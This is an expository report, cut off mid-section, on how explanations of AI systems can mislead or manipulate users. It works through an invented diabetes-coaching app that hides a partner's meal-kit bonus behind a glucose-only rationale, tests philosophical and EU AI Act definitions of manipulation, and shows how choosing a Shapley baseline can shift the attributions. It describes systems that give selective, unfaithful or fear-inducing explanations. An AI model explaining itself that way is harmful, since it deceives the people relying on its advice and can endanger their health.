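# How explanations of AI systems can manipulate their users

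## What explanations of AI systems are and what they can distort

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that develops methods for giving people reasons for a system's outputs, such as why a bank's software turned down a loan application or why a hospital's model rates one patient as more at risk than another. The reasons can come as a chart, a shaded image or a sentence. The idea goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that drew conclusions from rules that specialists had supplied. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes the explanations of that period as typically those rules put into words. Interest faded, then returned in the 2010s with machine learning, where a model derives its behaviour from data and there is usually no readable rule to show.

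*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that demand for explanations arises because developers score a model on how well it predicts, while the people affected by its decisions also care about things the score leaves out, such as whether a hiring algorithm is fair and lawful. Lipton gives the example of a model that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. These patients had died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively, so a hospital that used the model for triage would have withheld the treatment that kept them alive. A doctor who saw asthma listed as a reason for low risk could have caught the problem.

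*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes that an explanation should help the person affected by a decision to understand it, contest it, or change what she does to get a favourable decision next time. The law also creates some pressure to explain decisions, though how much is disputed. The provider, meaning the party that builds or runs the system and decides which explanation the user sees, has its own motive to explain, because explanations can make users more willing to accept and rely on a computer's guidance. Mueller and colleagues cite many studies that found this effect, which benefits users only when the guidance is good.

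### One recommendation, explained three ways

In an invented example, a diabetes-coaching app scores every meal plan on its list and recommends the one with the highest score. Its user injects insulin, measures her blood glucose with a finger-prick meter and uploads the readings a few times a day. One evening the app recommends a low-carbohydrate plan "because your evening glucose is high". The provider also has a contract with a company that sells meal kits for that plan, and the scoring model adds points to plans that the partner supplies. The low-carbohydrate plan starts at 0.50 and gains 0.12 for the high evening readings and 0.18 for the partner's kits, for a total of 0.80. The runner-up, a balanced plan without kits, scores 0.70 whatever the readings are.

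A *feature attribution* gives each input a share of the credit for the output. In the app it would be a bar chart, with a bar of 0.12 for evening glucose and a longer one of 0.18 for the partner. These shares come from simple addition, but in most modern models the inputs interact, so the shares have to be estimated. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists the main ways to do this: delete or mask an input and measure how far the output moves; fit a simple model that imitates the complex one near the case being explained (LIME); or average what an input contributes across many combinations of the other inputs (Shapley methods, of which SHAP is the best known). With any of these methods, someone still decides which bars to draw. A chart headed "your health factors" that showed only the glucose bar would leave out the partner's larger share without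 containing a false number.

A *counterfactual explanation* tells the user what change in the input would have changed the output. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan with £45,000. Software finds such explanations by searching for the smallest change that would change the decision while everything else stays the same. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) says the aim is to give practical steps towards a different result. In the app example, the user would have got the balanced plan with normal evening readings, since 0.80 less 0.12 is 0.68. She would also have got it if the partner did not sell kits for the other plan, since that leaves 0.62. Several counterfactuals are usually available, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge, so a provider that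 shows only one has chosen which one the user sees. They think that showing a range may often help more than showing only the closest.

Counterfactuals also describe the model, but people can easily take them as describing the body. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict diabetes risk among women of Pima heritage from eight measurements, and generated counterfactuals from it. One woman, for example, would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin reading had been 154.3. Wachter and colleagues state that the method uses no causal model and treats the measurements as independent. A patient could well mistake the insulin reading for a treatment target.

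A *rationale* is an explanation in ordinary sentences, like the one the app displays. Lipton discusses a system in which one model chose the moves in a game and a second model, trained on what human players had said about their own moves, supplied the commentary. The commentary could sound right even if it misdescribed how the first model chose. The app uses a cruder method, a template that inserts the health reading that contributed most after the word "because". The template can never give a commercial reason because it has no slot for one. Language models write free-form rationales, and many also produce a *chain of thought*, a step-by-step text before the answer.

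All three of the app's explanations are *post-hoc*: a separate method produces them after the decision. Lipton notes that this lets developers explain an opaque model without giving up any of its predictive performance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that standard training rewards only prediction, so nothing ties the terms of a later explanation to whatever drives the output. A post-hoc explanation may be correct, but there is no guarantee. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that scientific models simplify too, and that a simplified explanation can still give real insight if people stay aware of where it departs from the truth. This is a fair defence when a developer uses the explanation, because a developer can rerun the model and compare. It is much weaker for the app's user, who sees one sentence and has no means of verifying it, a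 problem that Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out for users generally in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that much of the earlier literature conflated: *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can have either without the other, and they suggest the worst case may be a plausible but unfaithful one, for instance when a judge mistakes the stated reasons behind a reoffending score for the model's real ones.

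Even a correct explanation can be unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that a model may reach the right conclusion by a different route from the one the explanation gives. The user's evening glucose is high, and a dietitian might recommend the same plan for that reason, but neither fact shows what moved the app's score. The glucose readings account for 0.12 of the 0.30 that the plan gained over its starting value, so the app's sentence is partly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg would want faithfulness graded by degree like this. They argue that every explanation is an approximation that loses something, so a strict pass-or-fail test would fail them all. Still, leaving out the largest influence is different from approximating many small ones.

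People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Asking users whether an explanation is good therefore measures its plausibility. Even if an explanation helps users make better decisions, it may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would perform better, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides.

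The distinction matters because plausibility is easier to improve than faithfulness. Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy users might end up, "deliberately or not", with misleading ones. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. If a provider tests ten wordings of the app's sentence and keeps the one that sells the most meal plans, it has selected for plausibility alone, possibly without anyone intending to deceive.

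### Mental models and overreliance

An explanation that works changes the user's *mental model*, her picture of what the system does, how it works and where it fails. Mueller and colleagues say a good mental model includes the system's limits and boundary conditions, and they suggest testing whether the user can predict what the system will do, including its mistakes.

Baer and colleagues ran a version of that test with 200 people. Participants looked at artificial line graphs with highlighted regions and predicted how a simulated AI would classify each one. The highlights matched the region that determined the answer by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the group. Accuracy was lower at 70 and 55 per cent than at 100, but even with perfect highlights only some participants predicted well above chance. Some of those who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the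 AI had used. In exploratory analyses, people's ratings of their own understanding corresponded to their accuracy only in the group with fully correct highlights. The task was deliberately abstract, so the figures do not carry over to a health app, but the study suggests that people's sense of having understood is unreliable when the explanation is inaccurate.

*Overreliance* means following a system's advice when the advice is wrong, so relying on a system more is not necessarily overreliance. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with an AI's help. When participants had full information about the house, those who had seen counterfactuals with ranges of values handed the estimate to the AI more often than those who had seen no explanation; feature importance scores and single-value counterfactuals made no significant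 difference. Participants also tended to make larger errors when they trusted themselves, so the extra reliance probably helped them. The app's user would be overrelying on it if she followed a plan that was unsafe for her, for example because nobody had adjusted her insulin.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) makes a stronger claim, based on experiments, that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and do not weigh its content. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises a similar worry that users may over-rely on a language model's chain of thought even when it is incorrect. Baer and colleagues reviewed the wider literature and found mixed results. Several studies report that explanations increase reliance whether or not the AI is right, while others report that explanations reduce overreliance.

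### Three false beliefs and three sources

In *Risk and Exposure of XAI in Persuasion and Argumentation*, Carli, Najjar and Calvaresi (2022) study persuasive technologies, which are systems designed to steer people's habits and choices, such as coaching apps. They dispute the assumption that merely providing an explanation protects the user. An explanation that takes too much effort makes people pay less attention and jump to conclusions. People faced with many possible outcomes lump them together as general "perils", and even those who understand a risk tend to underestimate the consequences of their own actions.

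From this they conclude that an explanation may give a user a false picture of the device's capabilities, of "the extremes of the interaction", or of the reasons behind the recommendation. They say the distortion can start in the device's programming, in the dynamics that develop during the interaction, or in the user's psychology, such as the tendency to take in only what supports one's existing view (*confirmation bias*) or to value a goal above the risks of reaching it (*goal-overvaluation*). The distortion does not require bad faith, and they treat manipulation, which they define separately, as one possible result.

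Carli and colleagues do not define "extremes". Elsewhere they use "extremes of manipulation" to mean what counts as manipulation, so the word may refer to the basic terms of the interaction. This report takes it to mean how badly, and under what conditions, the use of an AI system can go wrong, which fits their remarks about misjudged risk.

The user believes the app monitors her glucose continuously, but it has only the readings she uploads. She overlooks the danger of low blood sugar, which can make someone on insulin seriously ill if they cut carbohydrates sharply without lowering the dose. She also thinks the app picked the plan for her health, when the ranking favours the partner's meal kits. As these invented examples illustrate, any of the three sources could contribute to any of the beliefs, and Carli and colleagues do not pair particular beliefs with particular sources.

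| False belief | Programming | Interaction | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: "it watches my glucose all the time" | The template uses the present tense ("is high") for a reading that may be hours old | She asks if last night was fine, and the app answers from the last upload without giving the time | She takes a fluent reason as a sign of general competence |
| Extremes: "the worst that can happen is that it doesn't work" | The template names the reading that favours the plan and no risk | Weeks of encouraging messages make her less watchful | She wants lower readings badly enough to discount the danger |
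| Reasons: "it chose this for my health" | The template has no slot for the partner's contract | She asks why not the balanced plan, and the app repeats the glucose reading | She already blamed carbohydrates, so the reason confirms her view |

In an account close to this scheme, Sun says that unfaithful explanations can create unjustified confidence, hide failures and mislead users about why a model decided as it did. But the middle row shows why faithfulness is not enough. If the provider dropped the partner's bonus and glucose alone put the plan on top, the app's sentence would explain the ranking faithfully, but the user would know no more about low blood sugar than before.

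Carli and colleagues argue for the scheme but do not test it. The legal and psychological literature they cite makes the distortions credible but does not show how often they occur, how much harm they do, or what causes them. The user may have believed in continuous monitoring before she read any explanation, perhaps from an advertisement or because a friend's device works that way. To show that the explanation caused the belief, a researcher would have to compare people who saw the sentence with people who got the same recommendation without it. Separating the sources of a distortion is harder still, because a template that omits a risk misleads only readers who do not think of the risk themselves.

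## When a misleading explanation is manipulation

An explanation can leave a person with a false belief even though nobody manipulated her. She may have misread a clear sentence, or a developer may have made an honest mistake. Carli and colleagues note that there is still no agreed boundary between persuasion and manipulation, which they think helps explain why the law has had trouble curbing manipulation. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several boundaries, which differ most on true explanations that leave something out.

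### The explanation and the goal

In their working definition, Carli and colleagues count it as manipulation when an explanation is incorrect or biased, even if the recommendation serves a goal the user agreed to. They also count it as manipulation when the explanation is correct but the goal has drifted from the agreed one, and when both problems occur.

Small changes to the coaching app produce an example of each. Suppose the provider removes the partner's bonus, and the app ranks the low-carbohydrate plan first based only on the user's glucose readings. The plan serves her goal of lower readings, but to make sure she follows it, the app tells her that last night's reading was dangerous when it was only slightly above her target. This *false alarm* is a biased explanation for an agreed goal. Now suppose the provider restores the bonus, and the app says it recommends the plan "because your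 evening glucose is high and our partner sells kits for this plan". In this *disclosed bonus* case, the explanation is correct, but the ranking partly serves the partner's sales. The original app, which we can call the *hidden bonus* case, has both faults because its score includes the bonus but its explanation mentions only glucose.

The definition covers well-meant falsehoods as well as self-interested ones, and it does not require proof of the provider's intent. But it seems too strict in the case of the disclosed bonus. A user who knows about the partner can give the advice less weight, or decide that ready-made kits are worth having. If she then accepts the plan, she has arguably agreed to the new goal, and Carli and colleagues do not say whether agreement at that point counts. They also do not define "biased", although every explanation selects some reasons over others.

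The same paper also gives a narrower account. A persuaded person can retrace how she decided and recognise the reasons as her own, while a manipulated person does not know what ultimately moved her and so loses what the paper calls the "paternity" of her choice. The persuaded person's reasons may be emotional or even irrational, so long as they make sense to her. By this standard the disclosed bonus is persuasion, so the paper's two accounts classify it differently.

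### Deliberation, concealment and indifference

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that an attempt to influence people's choices is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage" their capacity to reflect and deliberate. His later *Defining Manipulation* (2025) describes manipulation as influence that does not respect that capacity, which helps to distinguish it from coercion and deception.

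The words "to the extent" make manipulation a matter of degree. For Sunstein, subliminal advertising is clearly manipulation, a deer-crossing sign clearly is not, and a vivid presentation of a mortgage's advantages is borderline. The false alarm would be fairly manipulative, because a frightened user is likely to act before she thinks. The *tested slogan* is a milder case. There is no bonus, and software tries ten truthful messages and keeps the one that gets the most users to accept the plan: "Your evening glucose is high. Don't throw away the progress you've made." This message presents a choice of dinner as a potential loss.

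Sunstein sees two objections to manipulation. It can treat people as instruments of someone else's will, and it can lead them to choices that are bad for them. The second objection is less reliable. A smoker who badly wants to quit may benefit from a little manipulation, and the false alarm might likewise bring the user's readings down. The false alarm would still be manipulation, because "sufficiently" refers to how much reflection takes place, not to whether the influence is justified. Sunstein accepts, for instance, that police officers may be right to manipulate would-be kidnappers.

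Sunstein deliberately leaves "sufficiently" open, which makes his definition hard to apply to an explanation that people read in two seconds. Few people deliberate about dinner, though someone who injects insulin has more reason to. Even if the user thinks carefully about her glucose, insulin and appetite, the provider will still have steered her, because she does not know about the contract and its hidden bonus. Sunstein can answer that a manipulator prevents people from assessing costs and benefits on their own terms, and that she cannot do this without knowing who gains. But then the problem is more that she lacks a fact than that she reflects too little.

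Some philosophers therefore treat concealment as central to manipulation. They hold that manipulating someone means influencing her decision in a way that she is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Persuasion is open and leaves her options unchanged. Coercion leaves her only one acceptable option, but she knows that it has done so. When an influence is hidden, she cannot take it into account in her decision. The hidden bonus is a textbook case because the user would be mistaken about why she was following the plan, even if she reasoned well and the plan turned out to be good for her.

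An influence on an explanation is hidden in the relevant sense when it violates a reasonable assumption that the user relies on. This answers the objection that nobody ever knows everything that shaped an explanation. A user of a health app assumes that the app ranks plans by their effect on health, and the contract violates that assumption. Not knowing who chose the font hardly makes the font manipulative, because the user can still be right about how the plans are ranked.

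Cases where openness does not help are harder to deal with. Carli and colleagues point out that manipulation can harm people even when someone has declared the risk. If the app added "we word our messages to keep you motivated", the tested slogan might work just as well. Defenders of the hidden-influence view can say that a user who recognises the pressure and gives in has simply acted on a bad reason. That is plausible for a single message, but less so when a user has received a similar one every evening for six months.

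The philosopher Michael Klenk has proposed an *indifference view*, on which an influence is manipulative if the influencer wants it to work but doesn't care whether it works by giving the person good reasons. The influence doesn't have to be false or hidden. The tested slogan is a clear case, because the software counts only acceptances. It would have kept a message with an irrelevant reason if that message had won more of them.

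Petrocchi, Tiribelli and Calvaresi (2025), in *Beyond Technical Transparency*, apply this view to language models, whose fluent writing can steer people's choices. They argue that XAI techniques mostly deal with how a model works and rarely tell users what kind of influence they are under. They propose a framework, which they call preliminary, of "explanatory metadata", layers of notes attached to an output that give informative, justificatory, causal and precautionary explanations. In the coaching app, a causal note might mention the partner's contract, and a precautionary one might tell insulin users to check their dose. One weakness is that the provider would also control the notes, and a provider that does not care whether its main message gives good reasons may not care about the notes either.

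The indifference view is also broad enough to count much ordinary advertising as manipulative. Some people will think this is correct, while others will think it shows that the definition is too broad.

### Whether manipulation needs intent

Chromik and colleagues (2019) write about dark patterns of explainability, borrowing a term for interfaces designed to trick people. Ehsan and Riedl use "explainability pitfalls" for harmful effects of explanations that nobody intended. The same explanation can be either, depending on the provider's intent. Without the bonus, the app's original sentence is faithful but doesn't warn about low blood sugar. Leaving out the warning is a dark pattern if the provider did it because the warning put people off the plan, and a pitfall if nobody thought of it, but the user faces the same danger either way.

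*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of each kind of harm. In one, the maker of a self-driving car blames an accident on poor road conditions or human error and does not mention the car's delayed braking. In another, an explanation unintentionally creates an illusion of understanding, and a doctor follows flawed advice because the explanation does not conflict with what she already believes.

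The case for requiring intent is that "manipulation" is an accusation and seems to imply a manipulator. People expect accidents of presentation to influence them, but they do not expect someone to interfere with their decisions. Versions of the hidden-influence view often require intent for this reason.

However, a provider can easily leave the choice of wording to software. Whoever had the slogan tested intended to influence people, since they decided to keep whatever wording got the most acceptances, but nobody decided to play on the user's fear of losing her progress. A definition of manipulation that required a plan to exploit a specific weakness would not cover this provider, or many others that optimise their messages automatically. The indifference view avoids this problem because it requires no such plan.

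Carli and colleagues are not entirely consistent about intent. They accept that explanations can distort choices without bad faith, but they describe manipulative techniques as practices directed at exploiting the vulnerabilities of a chosen person or group. They also hold that those who "tried to manipulate" are no less responsible if the target sees through the technique or ignores it, and trying implies intent. Their proposal that the law look at techniques instead of effects does have a practical advantage, since a regulator can inspect a template or the scoring rule of a wording test before anyone comes to harm, whereas it is very hard to prove what moved a particular user.

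The table applies the four accounts to the five variants. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions, because none of the philosophers or lawyers discusses this app. The missing caution is assumed to be an oversight.

| Variant | Three cases | Bypassed deliberation | Hidden influence | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bonus | Yes, both faults | Yes, a smaller reason looks like the main one | Yes | Yes |
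| Disclosed bonus | Yes, the goal has drifted | No | No | No, if the provider wants her to weigh it |
| False alarm | Yes, biased explanation | Yes, through fear | Yes, she cannot see the exaggeration | Yes, the provider uses whatever reason works |
| Tested slogan | Unclear, loaded but true | Mildly | Unclear, nobody planned the wording | Yes |
| Missing caution | Only if omission is bias | Borderline | No | Only if nobody cared whether she knew |

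All four accounts condemn the hidden bonus and the false alarm. The missing caution looks more like negligence, which may be just as dangerous.

### True but selective explanations

Every explanation selects what to include, so selection alone does not make an explanation manipulative. Martens and colleagues argue that whether an explanation is good depends on the goal, the person and the context. They list five purposes: getting people to accept a system, justifying a particular decision, revealing faulty reasoning, improving the model, and helping people learn over the longer term. A developer looking for errors may want a lot of detail, a rejected borrower may want to know the one change that would get her the loan, and an auditor may want formal documentation. Martens and colleagues also expect more from explanations in high-risk uses such as credit scoring than in targeted advertising.

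They define a good explanation in general as one that fits the recipient's mental model, but this cannot be the whole test for manipulation. If a user already blames carbohydrates for her high readings, the app's sentence fits her mental model very well, which is partly why she does not ask about the partner. Their list of purposes is more useful here. The hidden-bonus sentence is good for getting the plan accepted but bad for revealing faulty reasoning, so the provider has chosen an explanation that serves its own purpose at the expense of the user's.

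Martens and colleagues call explanations of this kind "cherry-picked". In their example, a bank tells a woman that she would have got a loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a loan $100,000 smaller. The bank deliberately withholds a much simpler counterfactual, that she would have got the loan if she were a man. Its statement may be accurate, but it misleads her because she will assume it gives the reasons that mattered.

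Sunstein reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thinks it is generally hard to call providing facts manipulation, but he makes an exception for disclosures that focus people's attention on one aspect of a situation. For example, opponents of compulsory labels on genetically modified food complain that the labels, though true, suggest a danger for which they see no objective reason. Sellers can do the same by making a real feature of a product look much more important than it is. The app does this when it presents glucose, worth 0.12, as the only reason for a ranking in which the partner's bonus was worth 0.18.

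Carli and colleagues add that a recommendation may have several outcomes while the explanation justifies it by only one. The low-carbohydrate plan may lower the user's readings, but it also earns the provider money and can cause low blood sugar if she does not adjust her insulin. An explanation that mentions only her readings leaves out the other two outcomes.

An explanation can reasonably be called misleading if it omits a fact that would change how a sensible user judged the stated reason. The partner's contract and the need to adjust insulin are such facts, but the number of recipes in the plan is not. Accounts of manipulation differ over whether the provider must also have intended the omission, hidden it or simply not cared about it.

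### Where honest persuasion ends

Explaining and persuading are different, though a single sentence can do both. *Computational Persuasion and Explainable AI* (Hunter, 2021) illustrates this with vaccines. Saying that the Pfizer vaccine needs very cold storage because it is biologically unstable explains something without persuading anyone. "Take the covid vaccine. Everyone else is" tries to persuade but explains nothing. Telling people to take the vaccine because it will substantially lower their risk of serious illness does both.

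Hunter also sorts methods of persuasion by how manipulative they are. Giving people information and correcting their misconceptions are not manipulative. Emotional language, framing and appeals to authority are mildly manipulative. Dishonesty, bullying and exploiting people's biases or ignorance are substantially manipulative. The tested slogan would count as mildly manipulative, and the false alarm and the hidden bonus would count as substantially manipulative.

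Hunter's own work shows how hard it can be to stay in the harmless group. He and his collaborators built a chatbot to persuade people to cycle to work. It had 51 arguments and eight kinds of concern, such as health, time and personal finances, and it chose arguments that matched the concerns a person ranked highest. Suppose someone objects that cycle lanes cost the city too much. The chatbot could reply that cycling infrastructure helps the local economy and brings in tax, or that cycling is cheaper for individuals than driving or public transport. If the person cares more about her own finances than the city's, the chatbot picks the second reply, which does not answer her objection.

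In a trial with 100 people recruited online, 6 per cent of those who used this chatbot moved from a negative to a positive view of cycling, and none moved the other way. With a baseline chatbot, 6 per cent became positive and 4 per cent became negative. Hunter reports a statistically significant improvement, but the difference amounts to the few people who turned against cycling after using the baseline chatbot.

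Hunter concludes that XAI should borrow from this kind of work, model the user and choose explanations that are likely to resonate with her. Carli and colleagues are warier because they think that tailoring explanations to a person's profile makes it hard to tell good intentions from bad. They would prefer explanations that respond to the questions and counterarguments the user raises during the conversation. Under their approach, the cycling chatbot would have to discuss the city's budget. Both positions have some merit. An explanation that ignores what a person cares about may be useless to her, but choosing a relevant reason because she needs it is different from choosing whatever reason will persuade her.

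According to Carli and colleagues, honest persuasion starts from the user's stated goal and leaves her free to ignore the advice or do the opposite. The explanation should concentrate on evidence that the recommended behaviour would serve her goal, rather than on urging her to do it. For example, the app could tell her that low-carbohydrate dinners usually lower evening readings and that hers have been high all week. Telling her "Don't throw away the progress you've made" would pressure her without giving her any more evidence.

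### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative uses of AI. When the Act was still a proposal, Carli and colleagues argued that explanations in persuasive technologies should be analysed under Article 5 instead of Article 13, which dealt with transparency, although they did not want such explanations banned as a class. The proposed ban covered only "subliminal techniques". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the final text added manipulative and deceptive techniques after amendments from the European Parliament. This change makes the ban much more relevant to ordinary on-screen text.

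The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, set out the conditions, all of which must be met. LexisNexis' *Commission issues Guidelines on prohibited AI practices under AI Act* notes that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The Commission favours a narrow reading, partly because fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A basic condition is that someone has put the AI system on the market, put it into service or used it, so an app on sale qualifies but a laboratory prototype does not.

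**Technique.** The system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. According to the Commission, deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and undermining their free choice. The false alarm and the hidden bonus fit this description. The Commission also lists "misdirection", drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another, as a subliminal technique. A chart that showed only the glucose bar might therefore also count as subliminal.

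The tested slogan could count as purposefully manipulative even if nobody intended it to manipulate, because the Commission says that a system can pick up manipulative techniques unintentionally from its training data or from human feedback. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. It is doubtful whether the missing caution counts as purposefully manipulative, because the statement is true and the caution was left out by accident. The disclosed bonus does not count if the disclosure is clear.

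The technique must have either the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, so intent is sufficient but not necessary. The provider cannot avoid this test by describing its app as a health coach, because the Commission distinguishes a manipulative objective from the purpose stated in a product's documentation. The hidden bonus could qualify by its objective if the provider left out the contract in order to sell more kits. The slogan would have to qualify by its effect, unless a court treated gaining acceptances as the system's own objective, which the guidelines allow.

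**Distorted behaviour.** The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. An informed decision requires knowing the options and their risks and benefits. Following EU consumer law, the Commission does not require proof that anyone's decision changed, only that the technique was likely to change it. Authorities usually consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, here people with diabetes, but they can consider a particular individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. The Commission also cites a Court of Justice ruling that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision.

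The hidden bonus probably meets this condition. Without the partner's 0.18 bonus, the app would have recommended the balanced plan, and many users who knew this would have chosen that plan. The false alarm probably meets the condition too. The slogan may not, because the Commission excludes minor influences and lawful persuasion.

**Significant harm.** The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Severe low blood sugar would qualify, but bruises and temporary discomfort do not, and the price of some meal kits probably would not. The hidden bonus and the false alarm would therefore fall under the ban only if they were reasonably likely to lead insulin users to start the plan without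 changing their dose, and if the provider could have foreseen this and failed to take suitable precautions.

The closest example in the guidelines is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and leads some of them into dangerous habits, such as excessive exercise without rest or water. The Commission says the ban would apply even if the provider intended neither the behaviour nor the harm. The app's missing caution is similar because it also exposes the user directly to serious danger. But the chatbot exploits a vulnerability, while the app only fails to mention a risk, so a court might well find that the app used no prohibited technique.

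Carli and colleagues would have treated the result of a manipulative technique as almost irrelevant, but the Act bans such techniques only if they are likely to cause harm. The hidden bonus can therefore be manipulation on all four philosophical accounts and still fall outside Article 5(1)(a). It could still be unlawful, because the Commission stresses that other EU law continues to apply, including the rules on unfair commercial practices. Those rules cover misleading practices that could cause consumers to buy things they would not otherwise have bought, which better describes a health app that conceals why it recommends a partner's meal kits.

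## Technical results: one decision, many explanations

The coaching app misleads its user by leaving the partner out of its explanation. A provider can often mislead users even with a complete and correct explanation, because most decisions have more than one to choose from. The explanation depends on the method the provider uses, the method's settings, and which of several equally accurate models the provider explains. Researchers have measured how much explanations can vary with these choices.

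### The Shapley value and its baseline

The Shapley value, the rule behind SHAP, comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides what a group earns among its members. For a model, the calculation starts from a *baseline*, a reference case such as an average customer, and replaces the baseline's values with the real person's values one at a time. The amount each replacement changes the model's score can depend on which inputs were replaced before it, so an input's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders.

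*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) gives the standard formula for the share of input *i*:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, and *S* is any group of inputs without *i*. With a single baseline, *v(S)* is the model's score when the inputs in *S* have the person's values and the rest have the baseline's. The term in square brackets is the change in the score when *i* joins *S*, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which the inputs before *i* are exactly those in *S*.

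*Explaining the "Why"* (2026) lists four properties that together single out the Shapley value. The shares add up to the whole difference from the baseline. An input that never changes the score gets nothing, and two inputs that always contribute the same amount get equal shares. If a score is the sum of two other scores, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two. The theorem applies to a given *v*, and someone has to choose the baseline that defines *v*, so the shares depend on that choice even though the Shapley value looks like the one fair way to divide the credit.

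Suppose a lender calculates a risk score of 2*a* + 3*b*, where *a* is the number of late payments in the past year and *b* is the number of other loans. An applicant with *a* = 4 and *b* = 2 scores 14. The lender explains her score by comparing her with a baseline customer who has one late payment and two other loans, and who scores 8. The gap is 6 points. Raising late payments from one to four adds 6 points, whether this step comes first or second. Late payments get all 6 points, because the number of loans is the same for both people and adds nothing.

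Now suppose the baseline customer has four late payments and no other loans. This customer also scores 8, so the gap is again 6, but this time the other loans account for all of it.

| Baseline (*a*, *b*) | Baseline's score | Points for late payments | Points for other loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| (2.5, 1) | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| (4, 0) | 8 | 0 | 6 |

The model, the applicant and the method are the same in every row, and every calculation is correct. A lender that also sold debt-consolidation loans would have a reason to prefer the last row.

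The coaching app's provider could use the same freedom to draw every bar on the chart and still conceal the partner's influence. The low-carbohydrate plan scores 0.80. Suppose the baseline is the same plan for a user with normal evening readings, which scores 0.68. Both scores include the partner's bonus, so the chart attributes the whole gap of 0.12 to glucose and none of it to the partner.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tables of data rarely have a neutral baseline, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attribution. Even using an average as the baseline has odd effects. In an example in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a person of average height and weight gets an attribution of zero for both because she does not differ from the baseline.

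*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such cases "disagreement without error". In its example, a model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the baseline sets both to 0, each input gets half the credit, since neither has any effect without the other. If the baseline sets the first to 1 and the second to 0, the second input gets all the credit.

Software often averages over many cases from a dataset instead of using a single baseline, so the explanation depends on which data is chosen. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example in which the model's score is the first input minus the square of the second, and a person's inputs are 16 and 4. If the second input is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the data, its Shapley value for her is −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the value is +12. Raising that input would lower her score in both cases,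 so she would make her own result worse if she read the +12 as a reason to raise it.

The versions of the Shapley value also treat correlated inputs differently. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes an interventional version, which fills in missing inputs independently of the known ones, from a conditional version, which takes the known ones into account. The conditional version can give credit to an input the model never uses if that input correlates with one it does use. This may be informative when, for example, a lender's model ignores ethnicity but uses postcodes that closely track it, but it misleads a reader who wants to know which inputs the model uses.

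*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that versions of the Shapley value give such different results that the uniqueness theorem becomes "meaningless" as a justification. It proposes a single-baseline version with its own uniqueness theorem, but the provider would still have to pick the baseline. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) adds that the result depends on which output the provider explains. The same model can produce a probability, the logarithm of the odds, or a yes or no. Switching between these can change the sign of an input's share and which input ranks first.

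### Disagreement between methods

Data scientists often run into conflicting explanations, which researchers call the *disagreement problem*. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies who used explanation methods in their work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They considered two explanations to disagree if the top inputs, their order or their signs differed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

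Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. *Feature agreement*, for example, is the proportion of top inputs that two explanations share, while *rank agreement* also requires the inputs to be in the same positions. They then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets.

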